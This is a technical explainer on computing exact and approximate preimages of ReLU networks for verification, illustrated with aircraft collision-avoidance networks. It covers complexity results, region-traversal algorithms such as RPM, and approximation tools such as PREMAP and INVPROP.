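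In practice, engineers limit the inputs. HCAS positions range from −56,000 to 56,000 feet along each of two axes, and the relative heading covers one full circle. Adding the six inequalities that set these limits to every piece makes each piece a polytope. If both inputs in the worked example range from −5 to 5, the wedge where both units are off becomes a triangle with corners (0, 0), (−5, 5) and (−5, −5).

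Without such limits, a preimage can include inputs far from the training data. Forets and Schilling trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on 100 samples of the parabola x²/20, with x between −20 and 20. They computed the preimage of the outputs from 100 to 105 and found two intervals, from −80.88 to −77.35 and from 68.46 to 71.48. The parabola takes those values when x is between −45.83 and −44.72 or between 44.72 and 45.83. The preimage is exact for the network, which no longer follows the parabola outside the training range.

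They also proved that this network never gives a negative output, by showing that the preimage of the outputs at or below zero is empty. This case is easy because the last layer computes the output as 0.33 plus positive multiples of three hidden units, none of which can be negative. Every piece is therefore empty at the first ReLU step, and the calculation doesn't have to reach the earlier layers.

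### Which layers fit

The method works for any network that can be rewritten as affine maps and ReLUs. Matoba and Fleuret point out that this covers much more than collision avoidance networks. Convolution, the standard operation in image networks, is linear, and so is average pooling. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, has no effect after training. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values between layers, becomes a fixed affine map.

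Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, takes a little algebra. For two values p and q,

max(p, q) = ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q) − ReLU(−q)

The last two terms together equal q, and the first adds the amount, if any, by which p exceeds q. Repeating this step gives the maximum of any number of values.

A residual block adds its input back to its output, computing W₂ ReLU(W₁x) + x. Both terms contain the same x, so they must be treated together. For a fixed activation pattern ν, the block is the linear map (W₂ diag(ν) W₁ + I)x, where I is the identity matrix. The preimage again has one polyhedron per pattern, and the on and off conditions now apply to the entries of W₁x.

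Softmax fits only in a limited sense. Many classifiers end with this function, which turns scores into probabilities by dividing each exponential e^yᵢ by the sum of them all. It never changes which score is highest, so one can remove it when the question is only which class or advisory the network picks. One cannot remove it when the question concerns the probabilities. With three classes, the first has a probability of at least 90% when

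e^(y₂ − y₁) + e^(y₃ − y₁) ≤ 1/9

The boundary of this set is curved, so the set is not a polyhedron.

All of these layers except softmax are continuous and piecewise affine. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) includes a proof that the preimage of a polyhedron under any such function is a finite union of polyhedra. Networks with smooth activation functions generally need approximations. In *BernBRS*, Albool and Shoukry (2026) work with polynomial activations and compute one set inside the preimage and another that contains it. They observe that exact backward analysis has largely been limited to piecewise affine networks.

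### An older result

The central idea dates back to at least 1999, when Maire's *Rule-extraction by backpropagation of polyhedra* carried unions of polyhedra backwards through a network to turn its behaviour into readable rules. Thrun had already done something similar with intervals, passing a range for each unit forwards and backwards through the network. Intervals are easier to handle than polyhedra, but they can describe only boxes.

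Networks in the 1990s typically used the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLU. Maire replaced it with a chain of straight segments. An excerpt in Forets and Schilling's slides shows that the algorithm keeps splitting segments at the point of greatest error until the approximation is accurate enough. The extracted rules could match the original network as closely as the user wanted, but never exactly.

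ReLU networks are already piecewise linear, so the same procedure becomes exact. Forets and Schilling still had to fill what they call "a small technical gap". Earlier methods assumed bounded inputs, bounded activations, or an activation function that can produce every value, and ReLU violates the last two assumptions. They filled the gap by treating constant outputs separately and allowing unbounded polyhedra.

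Forets and Schilling suspect that few researchers know the older work, and the reference lists support this. Matoba and Fleuret do not cite Maire. Forets and Schilling wrote three years after Matoba and Fleuret but do not cite them.

### The experiment on horizontal advisories

Matoba and Fleuret tested the method on horizontal advisories, using data from Julian and Kochenderfer's HCAS code. They changed the training in two ways so that a much smaller network would be accurate enough.

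Matoba and Fleuret's first change was to train the network to pick the table's best advisory directly, rather than reproduce all five scores. They used a standard penalty called cross-entropy. Softmax turns the outputs into probabilities, and the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct advisory. The penalty is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Trained this way, a network with two hidden layers of 25 units was about as accurate as Julian and Kochenderfer's network with five layers of 25, at 97–98%. A two-layer network of the same size trained with squared error reached only about 93%.

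The smaller network is trained only to pick the best advisory and does not supply all the scores. ACAS X needs them when positions are uncertain or there are several intruders. Matoba and Fleuret argue that issuing an advisory requires knowing only which score is highest, but that is true only for a single intruder in a known position.

The second change used the left-right symmetry of an encounter. If x is the distance ahead, y the distance to the left and ψ the relative heading, the mirror image of (x, y, ψ) is (x, −y, −ψ), and its correct advisory is the same with left and right swapped. Matoba and Fleuret trained the network only on headings from 0 to π and used reflection for the rest, which halved the training data. In this simple form, the symmetry holds only if the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", because a previous left turn would also need reflecting. With both changes,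 a network with a single hidden layer of 24 units was more than 97% accurate. For the preimage calculation, they used a smaller network "for computational ease", with 16 units and an accuracy of about 96%.

Matoba and Fleuret then fixed the relative heading ψ so that the intruder's path was perpendicular to the ownship's. This removes one input, because the first layer multiplies ψ by a column of weights, and if ψ is constant, the product is a constant vector that can be added to the layer's bias. The remaining network has two inputs, x and y, and the preimage of each advisory is a set of polygons. They plotted these polygons over an area of roughly 35,000 by 30,000 feet.

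The plot replicates one by Julian and Kochenderfer, who evaluated their network on a fine grid of points and coloured each point by its advisory. Their network's plot contains small islands of "strong right" inside a region of "weak right", which do not occur in the score table. A pilot crossing one could receive a strong right, then a weak right, then a strong right again, even though the danger was steadily decreasing. Matoba and Fleuret conclude that a plausible plot matters more than a small difference in accuracy, especially as the table has jagged boundaries from its coarse grid. For that one heading, the exact polygons include every island in the plotted area, even those that would fall between sample points.

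The plotted network is much smaller than the networks the method is meant to help verify. It has 16 ReLUs and two free inputs, while each ACAS Xu network that Katz and colleagues studied has 300 ReLUs and five inputs. If the plotted network has a single hidden layer, like the 24-unit network, it has 149 adjustable parameters before the heading is fixed, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. It would also have only one ReLU step, so the plot would not test how the method splits pieces again at every layer. Matoba and Fleuret do not report the computing time or the number of polygons.

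Exact plots of an actual ACAS Xu network exist, but only for two-dimensional slices of its five inputs. Forets and Schilling's slides include one such plot, made with SyReNN, a tool that computes the exact boundaries between advisories on a slice. SyReNN's developers, Sotoudeh, Tao and Thakur, compared it with DeepPoly, a tool that bounds the scores over a region. With the slice divided into 25 × 25 cells, DeepPoly left most of the interesting area undecided, and with 100 × 100 cells its boundaries were still imprecise.

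## How many pieces an exact preimage has, and what it costs

An exact preimage can have a great many pieces and take a long time to compute, because each ReLU layer with n units can split one polyhedron into as many as 2ⁿ. The difficulty also depends on whether an engineer wants to decide if the preimage is empty, measure its size or list all its pieces.

### Deciding whether a preimage is empty

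A verifier only has to decide whether the part of the preimage inside the input set X is empty, but this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers believe none exists.

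Katz and colleagues published this result with Reluplex in 2017. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing an input and running the network on it, but they did not show that there is always a suitable input with few enough digits to check in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are on, which leaves a linear program that can be solved in polynomial time.

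The other half of the proof turns a logic problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula joins brackets such as (a or b or c) with "and", and the problem is whether some choice of true and false values makes every bracket true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. A network can add up these values, and with m brackets the sum reaches m only if all of them are true. Two more ReLUs per variable rule out values between 0 and 1, because for a small number ε the expression ReLU(ε − a) + ReLU(a + ε − 1) equals ε at a = 0 and a = 1 and is smaller in between. The inputs that meet all these conditions are the solutions of the formula, so anyone who can tell whether a preimage is empty can also solve 3-SAT.

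The problem remains NP-hard even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange prove this for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves it for networks with a single input, if they can be arbitrarily deep.

### Measuring a preimage

Finding what share of a region violates a property requires counting the violations, not just finding one. The counting problems that correspond to NP form the class #P. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) shows that counting the inputs that violate a property is #P-complete when the inputs lie on a finite grid. In its construction, each solution of a 3-SAT formula matches exactly one violating input, so counting the violating inputs also counts the solutions.

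They also describe an exact method that uses an ordinary verifier. The verifier checks whether a box contains a violation and whether it contains an input that satisfies the property. If the box contains both, the method halves it and repeats the checks on each half. In a small example with two inputs and a grid spacing of 0.01, the method finds 8,951 violations among 10,201 points, or 87.7%. The number of verifier calls rises so fast that the method is infeasible for even moderately large networks.

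Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026) say in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* that listing the exact preimage is also #P-hard, and they give this as the reason recent work approximates preimages.

### Writing the preimage down

These results leave open the possibility that a brilliant algorithm could make everything fast. For the list of pieces, no algorithm can, because the list itself may be too long. The standard example is the tent map,

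T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

On the interval from 0 to 1, T rises from 0 to a peak of 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0. If k copies of T are stacked, each taking the previous copy's output as its input, the affine map at the end of one copy merges with the one at the start of the next. The result is an ordinary ReLU network with k hidden layers of two units each.

Under one copy, the preimage of the outputs from ½ to 1 is the interval [¼, ¾]. Every output below 1 comes from two inputs, one on each side of the peak, so the preimage under two copies is two intervals, [⅛, ⅜] and [⅝, ⅞]. Each further copy doubles the number of intervals and halves their length. With k copies there are 2ᵏ⁻¹ intervals, so 20 ReLUs in 10 layers give 512 intervals, and 40 ReLUs in 20 layers give 524,288.

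Gaps separate the intervals, so no two can be merged, and any list of polyhedra that describes this preimage exactly has at least 512 entries. The other two tasks are trivial here. Doubling the input 1/1,024 ten times gives an output of 1, which proves that the preimage is not empty. The preimage's total length is 512 × 1/1,024 = ½, and it is the same for any number of copies.

An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 units each. One such layer can produce a zigzag with 50 straight segments, compared with two for the tent. Six of these layers would give 50⁶/2, or about 7.8 billion, separate intervals along a single input. Training is very unlikely to produce anything so regular, but the network is large enough to allow it.

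### Whether a preimage costs as much as a verification

Matoba and Fleuret conjecture that P = O(V), meaning that the computation needed to find a preimage, P, is at most a constant multiple of the computation needed for one verification, V. If so, finding five preimages, one per advisory, would take far less computation than verifying each of the millions of cells in a finely divided input space. They argue that a verifier may also have to go through every activation pattern in the worst case, which makes V about 2ᴺ for a network with N ReLUs, and that the preimage calculation produces at most that many sets.

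Verifying a network and computing its exact preimage take similar work if both are done by searching every activation pattern. Solving one linear program per pattern determines whether the preimage is empty, and the same inequalities describe each piece. But the two tasks can differ greatly for individual networks. For the stacked tent maps, verification takes one evaluation of the network, while writing out the preimage takes at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps.

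The conjecture could still hold in the worst case over all networks of a given size. Verification would then have to take exponential time for some networks, because writing out a preimage does. Proving that it does would settle whether P equals NP, which is still an open question. Matoba and Fleuret wrote in 2020 that they were working on a formal version of the conjecture.

### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

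Some lower bounds in this field assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted ETH with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, and supplied a machine-checked proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it separately. Both algorithms also count the solutions.

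The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the failure of ETH leaves its consequences without support but does not make them false. One of these consequences concerns enumerating linear regions, the polyhedra on which a network is a single affine map. Froese and colleagues consider a network with d inputs, ℓ layers including the output layer, and at most n units in each hidden layer. Such a network has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions, so a program can verify it by visiting them all. A September 2026 version of their paper describes this brute-force method as essentially optimal under ETH. Without ETH, a much faster method is again possible in principle, though nobody has found one.

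The NP-completeness and #P-hardness results hold without any assumption about how long 3-SAT takes to solve, because their proofs reduce one problem to another. The count for the tent map follows from arithmetic alone.

This is unlikely to make verifiers faster. Fortnow notes that the new algorithm doesn't speed up problems such as Subset Sum, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Network verification probably faces the same obstacle because it involves numerical weights. Even for 3-SAT, the gain is theoretical. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every formula a computer could store.

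### Why real networks have far fewer regions than 2ᴺ

The preimage of an advisory has at most one piece in each linear region, so it has no more pieces than the network has linear regions. N ReLUs have 2ᴺ on-off combinations, but most of these cannot occur for any input. In the earlier toy network ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1), for instance, both units could be on only if x were above 1 and below −1.

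With two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a straight line. N lines cut the plane into at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 regions. If the 16 units in Matoba and Fleuret's plotted network form a single layer, they create at most 137 regions, although there are 65,536 combinations of on and off units. With d inputs, the limit grows roughly as Nᵈ.

Later layers can divide every region again, but they often divide only some, because a unit's boundary misses most of the small regions. Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, trained a network with two inputs and hidden layers of ten and five units. The first layer made 20 regions. The second layer's five units could have cut each of these into 16, for a total of 320, but the actual total was 41.

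In *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, Vincent and Schwager (2022) use Nᵈ as a rule of thumb for deep networks too. The table compares this estimate with actual counts. "Van der Pol" is a network they trained to imitate an oscillator, and its ten-step version chains ten copies of that network.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | 2ᴺ | Nᵈ | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, one hidden layer | 2 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 400 | 91 |
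| Xu and colleagues, two hidden layers | 2 | 15 | 32,768 | 225 | 41 |
| Vincent and Schwager, random weights | 2 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 400 | 166 |
| Van der Pol, one step | 2 | 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1,600 | 248 |
| Van der Pol, ten steps | 2 | 400 | 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ | 160,000 | 33,946 |
| Ten tent maps | 1 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 1,024 |

The last row exceeds Nᵈ by a factor of 50, so Nᵈ is not a guaranteed upper bound. For networks with ordinary weights, it seems to overestimate the number of regions. It gives about 2 million regions for an HCAS network, with three inputs and 125 ReLUs, and 2.4 trillion for an ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Because the number of inputs is the exponent, exact methods are at least plausible for collision avoidance but hopeless for networks that read whole images.

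Vincent and Schwager write that nobody has a reliable way to predict the number of linear regions without enumerating them. That may remain so, because *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) shows that exact counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to decide whether there is more than one region.

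They also found six different definitions of a linear region in the literature, which makes published counts hard to compare. One of their examples, a network with two inputs and six ReLUs, has seven activation patterns. Two of these occur only along a half-line, so only five regions have area. Several of those five share the same affine function, so a definition based on the function alone gives three regions.

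### Reachable Polyhedral Marching, step by step

Vincent and Schwager's algorithm, Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM), moves from each region to its neighbours, so it never has to consider activation patterns that no input can produce.

1. Pick a starting input, run the network on it and record the activation pattern.
2. Read off the region's inequalities. With the pattern fixed, the value entering each ReLU is an affine function of the network's input, so each unit's on or off state gives one inequality.
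3. Remove the redundant inequalities. To test whether aᵀx ≤ b is needed, maximise aᵀx subject to all the others, which is a linear program. If the maximum is no more than b, the inequality adds nothing.
4. Cross each remaining boundary. Every inequality that survives is a face of the polyhedron with another region on the far side. Flip the units that switch there to get the neighbour's pattern.
5. Put any pattern not seen before on a waiting list, take the next one from the list and return to step 2. When the list is empty, the program has covered the whole input set.

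To compute a preimage, the program does one more calculation for each region. It pulls the output set back through the region's affine map, using the same rule as for a single affine layer, and intersects the result with the region. The intersection is either empty or one piece of the preimage.

The worked example with two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), shows the process. At the input (1, 0) both units are on, so the region is defined by x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, and neither inequality is redundant. Crossing the first boundary turns off h₁, and crossing the second turns off h₂. From either neighbouring region, the program reaches the region where both are off. Pulling back the "turn" condition in each of the four regions gives the same four pieces as the layer-by-layer calculation.

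Step 4 takes more care in deeper networks because flipping one unit can force others to flip. Suppose a unit in the second layer takes only h₁ as input. Where h₁ is on, this unit's boundary is also x₁ − x₂ = 0, so both units turn off at the same line. In the other direction, the second unit's input is zero until the program crosses the line, and then both units turn on. Vincent and Schwager prove that these are the only two cases to check, because a unit keeps its state unless its boundary coincides with the one being crossed or its input is zero throughout the region.

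Step 3 requires solving up to one linear program per inequality, or up to 300 per region for an ACAS Xu network. A preliminary test that encloses the region in a box can find up to 90% of the redundant inequalities with less computation.

### Timings on ACAS Xu

Vincent and Schwager tested RPM on Property 3, which forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead and approaching head-on. They compared RPM with Reluplex, its successor Marabou, and the fastest exact method of the time, from *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2020).

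The face-lattice method pushes the whole input box forwards through the network. At each ReLU, it checks which side of the unit's boundary each corner of a polytope lies on, and cuts the polytope in two if there are corners on both sides. To make the cuts fast, it stores every corner, edge and higher-dimensional face, and which faces contain which, instead of solving linear programs. It also stores the affine map that links each piece to its part of the input box, so it can trace unsafe outputs back to the complete set of inputs that cause them. The method suits networks with few inputs, since a box with five inputs has 32 corners and one with 100 inputs has 2¹⁰⁰.

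All four programs ran on a single processor core. Times are in seconds.

| Network | Property 3 | RPM | Face lattice | Reluplex | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₁,₇ | violated | 0.01 | 6.66 | 2.15 | 0.70 |
| N₁,₈ | violated | 0.01 | 5.45 | 4.32 | 1.49 |
| N₃,₈ | holds | 19.72 | 9.35 | 231.28 | 40.13 |
| N₅,₆ | holds | 31.92 | 17.28 | 366.39 | 54.07 |

RPM is hundreds of times faster than the face-lattice method when the property is violated and about half as fast when it holds. RPM finishes each region before moving to the next, so it can stop at the first one that contains a violation, which it must have found almost immediately in these two networks. The face-lattice method has no final results until it has taken every piece through every layer. When the property holds, RPM also has to visit every region, and its linear programs take longer than the face-lattice method's bookkeeping.

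The 0.01 seconds is therefore the time for a verification, not for computing a whole preimage. RPM stopped after computing one piece, and Vincent and Schwager do not report how long the rest would have taken.

The last two rows do measure complete preimages inside the box, and those preimages turned out to be empty. Both exact methods were faster than both verifiers, and the face-lattice method was at least three times as fast. This is the best evidence that Matoba and Fleuret's conjecture holds in practice, but it comes from two networks and one very small box of inputs, and verifiers have since become much faster.

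RPM needs little memory because it can move finished polyhedra to disk and keep only the activation patterns in memory, which take 300 bits per region for ACAS Xu. If a run is interrupted, the pieces found so far are all correct. Layer-by-layer methods have to hold all their intermediate polyhedra until the end.

### Traversing the regions one layer at a time

Xu and colleagues also move from one region to the next, but search one layer at a time. Their program starts with the regions made by the first layer alone. Inside each of these, the second layer's boundaries are straight, so the program can move between the smaller regions by flipping one unit at a time. It never has to compute which later units flip as a result, because it crosses first-layer boundaries only while working on the first layer.

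Two small regions that touch across a first-layer boundary are neighbours in RPM but not in the layered search. The test for a boundary also differs slightly from RPM's. The program reverses one inequality and uses a linear program to check whether any point satisfies the new set of inequalities. In the network with one hidden layer of 20 units, the starting region has four boundaries, so 16 of its 20 inequalities are redundant. Xu and colleagues argue that the layered search has less overhead than RPM, and it can stop early in the same way.

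In general, neither search can avoid visiting regions that contribute nothing to the preimage, because another piece might lie anywhere, as with the tent map. Vincent and Schwager found an exception for networks that are continuous functions with continuous inverses. For these networks, the preimage of a connected set is connected, so RPM can start inside it and ignore any region that does not border a piece it has already found. On the van der Pol network, which has this property, RPM computed a ten-step preimage by visiting 2,735 of the 33,946 regions, which took one minute instead of 16. The shortcut also worked for a network that models an aircraft taxiing on a runway. Before using it on the ACAS Xu networks, an engineer would have to show that they are invertible, and Vincent and Schwager's test for that requires the affine map of every region.

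## Approximate preimages with guarantees

Since an exact preimage can have too many pieces to list, researchers also compute under-approximations, which lie entirely inside the preimage, and over-approximations, which contain all of it. Every input in an under-approximation is guaranteed to produce an output in the specified set, while every input outside an over-approximation is guaranteed not to.

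Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a network never gives "clear of conflict" when the intruder is within 3,000 feet. If an over-approximation of that advisory's preimage comes no closer than 4,000 feet, the proof is complete, because the true preimage cannot come any closer. An under-approximation that stops at 4,000 feet would not prove this, since the network might also give "clear of conflict" at points the approximation leaves out. An over-approximation that reached in to 2,500 feet would also be inconclusive, because its points within 3,000 feet might all lie outside the true preimage.

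Suppose "clear of conflict" is the right advisory throughout a region of 100 square miles, and an under-approximation of that advisory's preimage covers 92 of them. The network then gives the right advisory in at least 92% of the region, so it satisfies a quantitative property with p = 0.92. An over-approximation covering 92 square miles would show only that the share is at most 92%. That could refute a claim that the share is at least 95%, but it could not confirm a claim that it is at least 90%.

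Dathathri, Gao and Murray (2019) made an early attempt to approximate preimages with symbolic interpolation. Given two sets of conditions that cannot both hold, an interpolant is a formula that follows from the first and contradicts the second, and it can be simpler than either. They used interpolants to describe a network's layers more simply than an exact preimage would. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023) point out in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* that the method's computing time still grows exponentially with the number of hidden units.

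### Two lines around each ReLU

Most later methods use linear relaxation, which replaces each undecided ReLU with two straight lines, one below it and one above. The worked example illustrates this with a network that has two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and outputs "clear" when h₁ + h₂ is at least 1. If x₁ ranges from 0 to 1 and x₂ from −1 to 1, the input box has an area of 2, and the exact preimage of "clear" inside it has an area of 1.25. This preimage consists of the right half of the box, where x₁ ≥ ½, and two small triangles in the left half, one at the top and one at the bottom.

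The input to the first unit, u = x₁ − x₂, ranges from −1 to 2, so the unit is on for some points in the box and off for others. Everywhere in that range,

αu ≤ ReLU(u) ≤ ⅔(u + 1)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line meets the ReLU at both ends of the range, and its error is largest at u = 0, where it gives ⅔ instead of 0. The lower line is exact for positive inputs if α = 1 and for negative inputs if α = 0. For a general range from l to m, with l negative and m positive, the upper line is m(u − l)/(m − l). A narrower range brings the two lines closer together, and a unit that is always on or always off needs no approximation.

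### From the lines to a union of polytopes

*PREMAP*, whose newest version appeared in 2025, describes a program of the same name that turns these lines into preimages. It starts from the condition on the outputs and works back to the inputs, replacing each undecided ReLU with one of its lines. In the example, "clear" requires h₁ + h₂ − 1 ≥ 0, and substituting the lower lines gives

α₁(x₁ − x₂) + α₂(x₁ + x₂) − 1 ≥ 0

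The left side is never greater than the true value of h₁ + h₂ − 1, so any point in the box that satisfies this inequality belongs to the preimage. The inequality and the limits of the box define one polytope that under-approximates the preimage. With nine advisories there would be eight such inequalities. Substituting the upper lines instead gives an over-approximation.

The program then adjusts the slopes α₁ and α₂ to make the polytope as large as possible. If both are 0, the inequality becomes −1 ≥ 0 and the polytope is empty. If one is 0 and the other is 1, the polytope is a triangle with an area of ½. If both are 1, the polytope is the right half of the box, with an area of 1. Its coverage, the approximation's volume divided by that of the exact preimage, is then 80%.

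PREMAP estimates a polytope's volume by drawing random points and counting how many fall inside. The count changes in jumps, so PREMAP replaces it with a smooth function of how far each point is from satisfying the inequalities, then adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to enlarge the polytope. A verifier adjusts the same slopes to improve the bound at the worst point of a region, which does not necessarily make the polytope larger.

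One polytope is rarely enough, so the program splits the box and repeats the procedure on each part. It tries halving each input's range and keeps the split that helps most. Here, halving the box along x₂ gains nothing, while halving it along x₁ adds one of the missing triangles and raises the coverage to 90%. If the program then halves the left part along x₂, it finds the other triangle, and the three polytopes together cover the preimage exactly.

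The over-approximation improves more slowly. On the undivided box, the upper lines give x₁ ≥ −¼, which excludes no part of it. After the same two splits, the upper lines exclude the points where 2x₁ + |x₂| is less than 1. This proves that the network never chooses "clear" there, but the approximation's area is still 120% of the true area.

PREMAP can also split on a ReLU, treating it as on in one part and off in the other, so the ReLU is represented exactly in both. This suits networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers. With few inputs, splitting the inputs usually works better, because one split can fix several ReLUs as on or off. For a network that balances a pole on a cart, input splitting reached 78% coverage with three polytopes, while ReLU splitting needed 106 to reach 75%.

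At each step the program splits the part with the largest estimated gap between the approximation and the preimage. It stops when it reaches a target coverage or a limit on the number of splits. The parts never overlap, so the result is a disjoint union of polytopes. This union is a valid approximation even if the program stops early.

### The VCAS comparison

The aviation test uses nine VCAS networks, each with a single hidden layer of 21 units. They are much smaller than Julian and Kochenderfer's VCAS networks. The relative altitude ranges from -8,000 to 8,000 feet, the ownship's vertical speed from -100 to 100 feet per second, and the time to loss of horizontal separation from 0 to 40 seconds. The intruder climbs at a constant 30 feet per second, which leaves three free inputs. The table gives averages over the nine networks for the preimage of "clear of conflict".

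| Method | Polytopes | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (Matoba and Fleuret) | 131 | 100% | 6,363 s |
| Under-approximation, 2023 version | 12 | 91.0% | 11.3 s |
| Under-approximation, 2025 version | 15 | 90.8% | 10.8 s |
| Over-approximation, 2025 version | 1 | 104.1% | 1.0 s |

The 2023 version was about 564 times as fast as the exact method, and the 2025 version about 590 times as fast. Much of this difference is probably due to a slow implementation of the exact method. Each of these networks has three free inputs and one layer of 21 units, so it has at most 1,562 linear regions. At the speed of Vincent and Schwager's region-by-region search, covering them all would take less than a minute.

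Approximation matters more for networks that exact methods cannot handle. *PREMAP* also tests a controller that steers a wingman aircraft towards a lead aircraft, with eight inputs and two hidden layers of 256 units. Reaching 75% coverage took 211 polytopes and 183 seconds. Tripling the range of one input increased this to 677 polytopes and 590 seconds.

On VCAS, the newer under-approximation omits 9.2% of the preimage on average. The network does choose "clear of conflict" at the omitted points, but the method cannot prove it. These points tend to lie close to the boundaries with other advisories, because the method omits a point whenever the error in its linear bounds exceeds the gap between the advisory's score and the next best score. The region between the under-approximation and the over-approximation, where neither shows whether the network chooses "clear of conflict", has a volume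 equal to about 13% of the preimage's.

The single polytope in the last row is a modest result, because the program could stop once the over-approximation's volume was at most 110% of the true volume. If the inputs that produce an advisory fill more than 91% of the input box, the whole box meets that target without excluding any inputs. Less common advisories can be harder to approximate. For one of them, the program needed 191 polytopes and 108 seconds on a single network.

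### What is proved and what is estimated

The polytopes of an under-approximation provably lie inside the preimage, but the coverage figures come from random sampling. This difference matters for quantitative properties. In one VCAS scenario, the ownship is climbing, the intruder is descending steadily, and "clear of conflict" is the right advisory throughout the input region. PREMAP found six polytopes that fill 90.8% of the region in 5.6 seconds, and reported that the network gives the right advisory in at least 90% of it.

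With 10,000 random points, an estimate near 90% has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, so a result that barely passes could be wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that sampling cannot give a sound guarantee, and their algorithm computed the exact volume before confirming a property. The algorithm printed in the 2025 version compares only the estimate with the threshold, although its proof of soundness assumes the exact volume. A proof therefore requires adding the exact calculation, which is manageable for a few polytopes in three dimensions.

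*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extends the program with confidence intervals for the volumes. For most of the paper's image tests, 2,000 samples gave intervals less than one percentage point wide. The extended version can also give more weight to samples from likely or dangerous situations. An engineer could use this to estimate the share of actual encounters that receive the right advisory, instead of the share of the input space. The estimate becomes unreliable if a few samples have most of the weight.

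### Using the output condition to tighten the bounds

PREMAP computes its initial bounds on each ReLU from the input box. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) presents INVPROP, a method for over-approximations that also uses the output condition. In the worked example, the output is "turn" when h₁ + h₂ is at most 1. Since h₂ cannot be negative, h₁ is at most 1, and so is the input to the first unit. The box alone allowed inputs up to 2. The tighter limit lowers the upper line from ⅔(u + 1) to ½(u + 1) and reduces its largest error from ⅔ to ½.

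In ordinary bound propagation, the bounds on each layer depend only on earlier layers, so one pass is enough. In INVPROP, they also depend on later layers, so it needs repeated passes through the network. In one test, the repeated passes shrank the over-approximation's volume by four orders of magnitude.

INVPROP builds the over-approximation from half-spaces. For each chosen direction, it calculates a limit on how far the preimage can extend. It adds the output condition to this calculation with a multiplier. Every non-negative multiplier gives a valid limit, so a poor choice makes the approximation looser, but it still contains the whole preimage. The method needs no linear programming solver and runs on graphics processors.

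Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on a simple moving object described by its position and velocity. They computed the set of states from which a neural controller would steer the object into an obstacle ten steps later. INVPROP took 18 seconds, and its approximation of this set had 1.46 times the true volume. The best earlier method available to them, ReBreach-LP, took 43 seconds and gave 4,021 times the true volume. For a simplified quadrotor with six state variables, they report an approximation 257 times smaller than the earlier method's, computed in about a third of the time. INVPROP is now part of the verifier α,β-CROWN.

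INVPROP has two main weaknesses. Tightening the bounds on every layer takes time that grows with the square of the network's depth. Also, a single intersection of half-spaces is convex, so it fits a preimage with separate pieces badly unless the program also splits the inputs. In the tests in *PREMAP*, INVPROP was faster and slightly tighter on a two-input parking task. On the wingman controller, INVPROP's approximation still had 188% of the true volume after six minutes, while PREMAP's reached 123% in nine seconds. *PREMAP* attributes this result to its choice of splits and suggests combining the two methods.

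### Guarantees that hold with high probability

Other methods are faster but allow a small error. RF-ProVe, which Marzari and colleagues published in 2026, runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and records which ones give the desired output. It then trains many shallow decision trees on the results. Each tree divides the input space into boxes, and RF-ProVe keeps the boxes in which every sample gave the desired output. A box with few samples might pass only by chance, so RF-ProVe draws n new points from each box and discards the box if any of them fails.

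The number n depends on two choices: R, the share of each box that must give the wanted output, and δ, the acceptable risk of being wrong. If the true share is below R, the chance that n independent points all pass is less than Rⁿ. Setting Rⁿ = δ gives

n = ln δ / ln R

With R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, the values that Marzari and colleagues use, n is 1,379. The formula requires no assumptions about the network, so it works for any number of layers and any type of unit.

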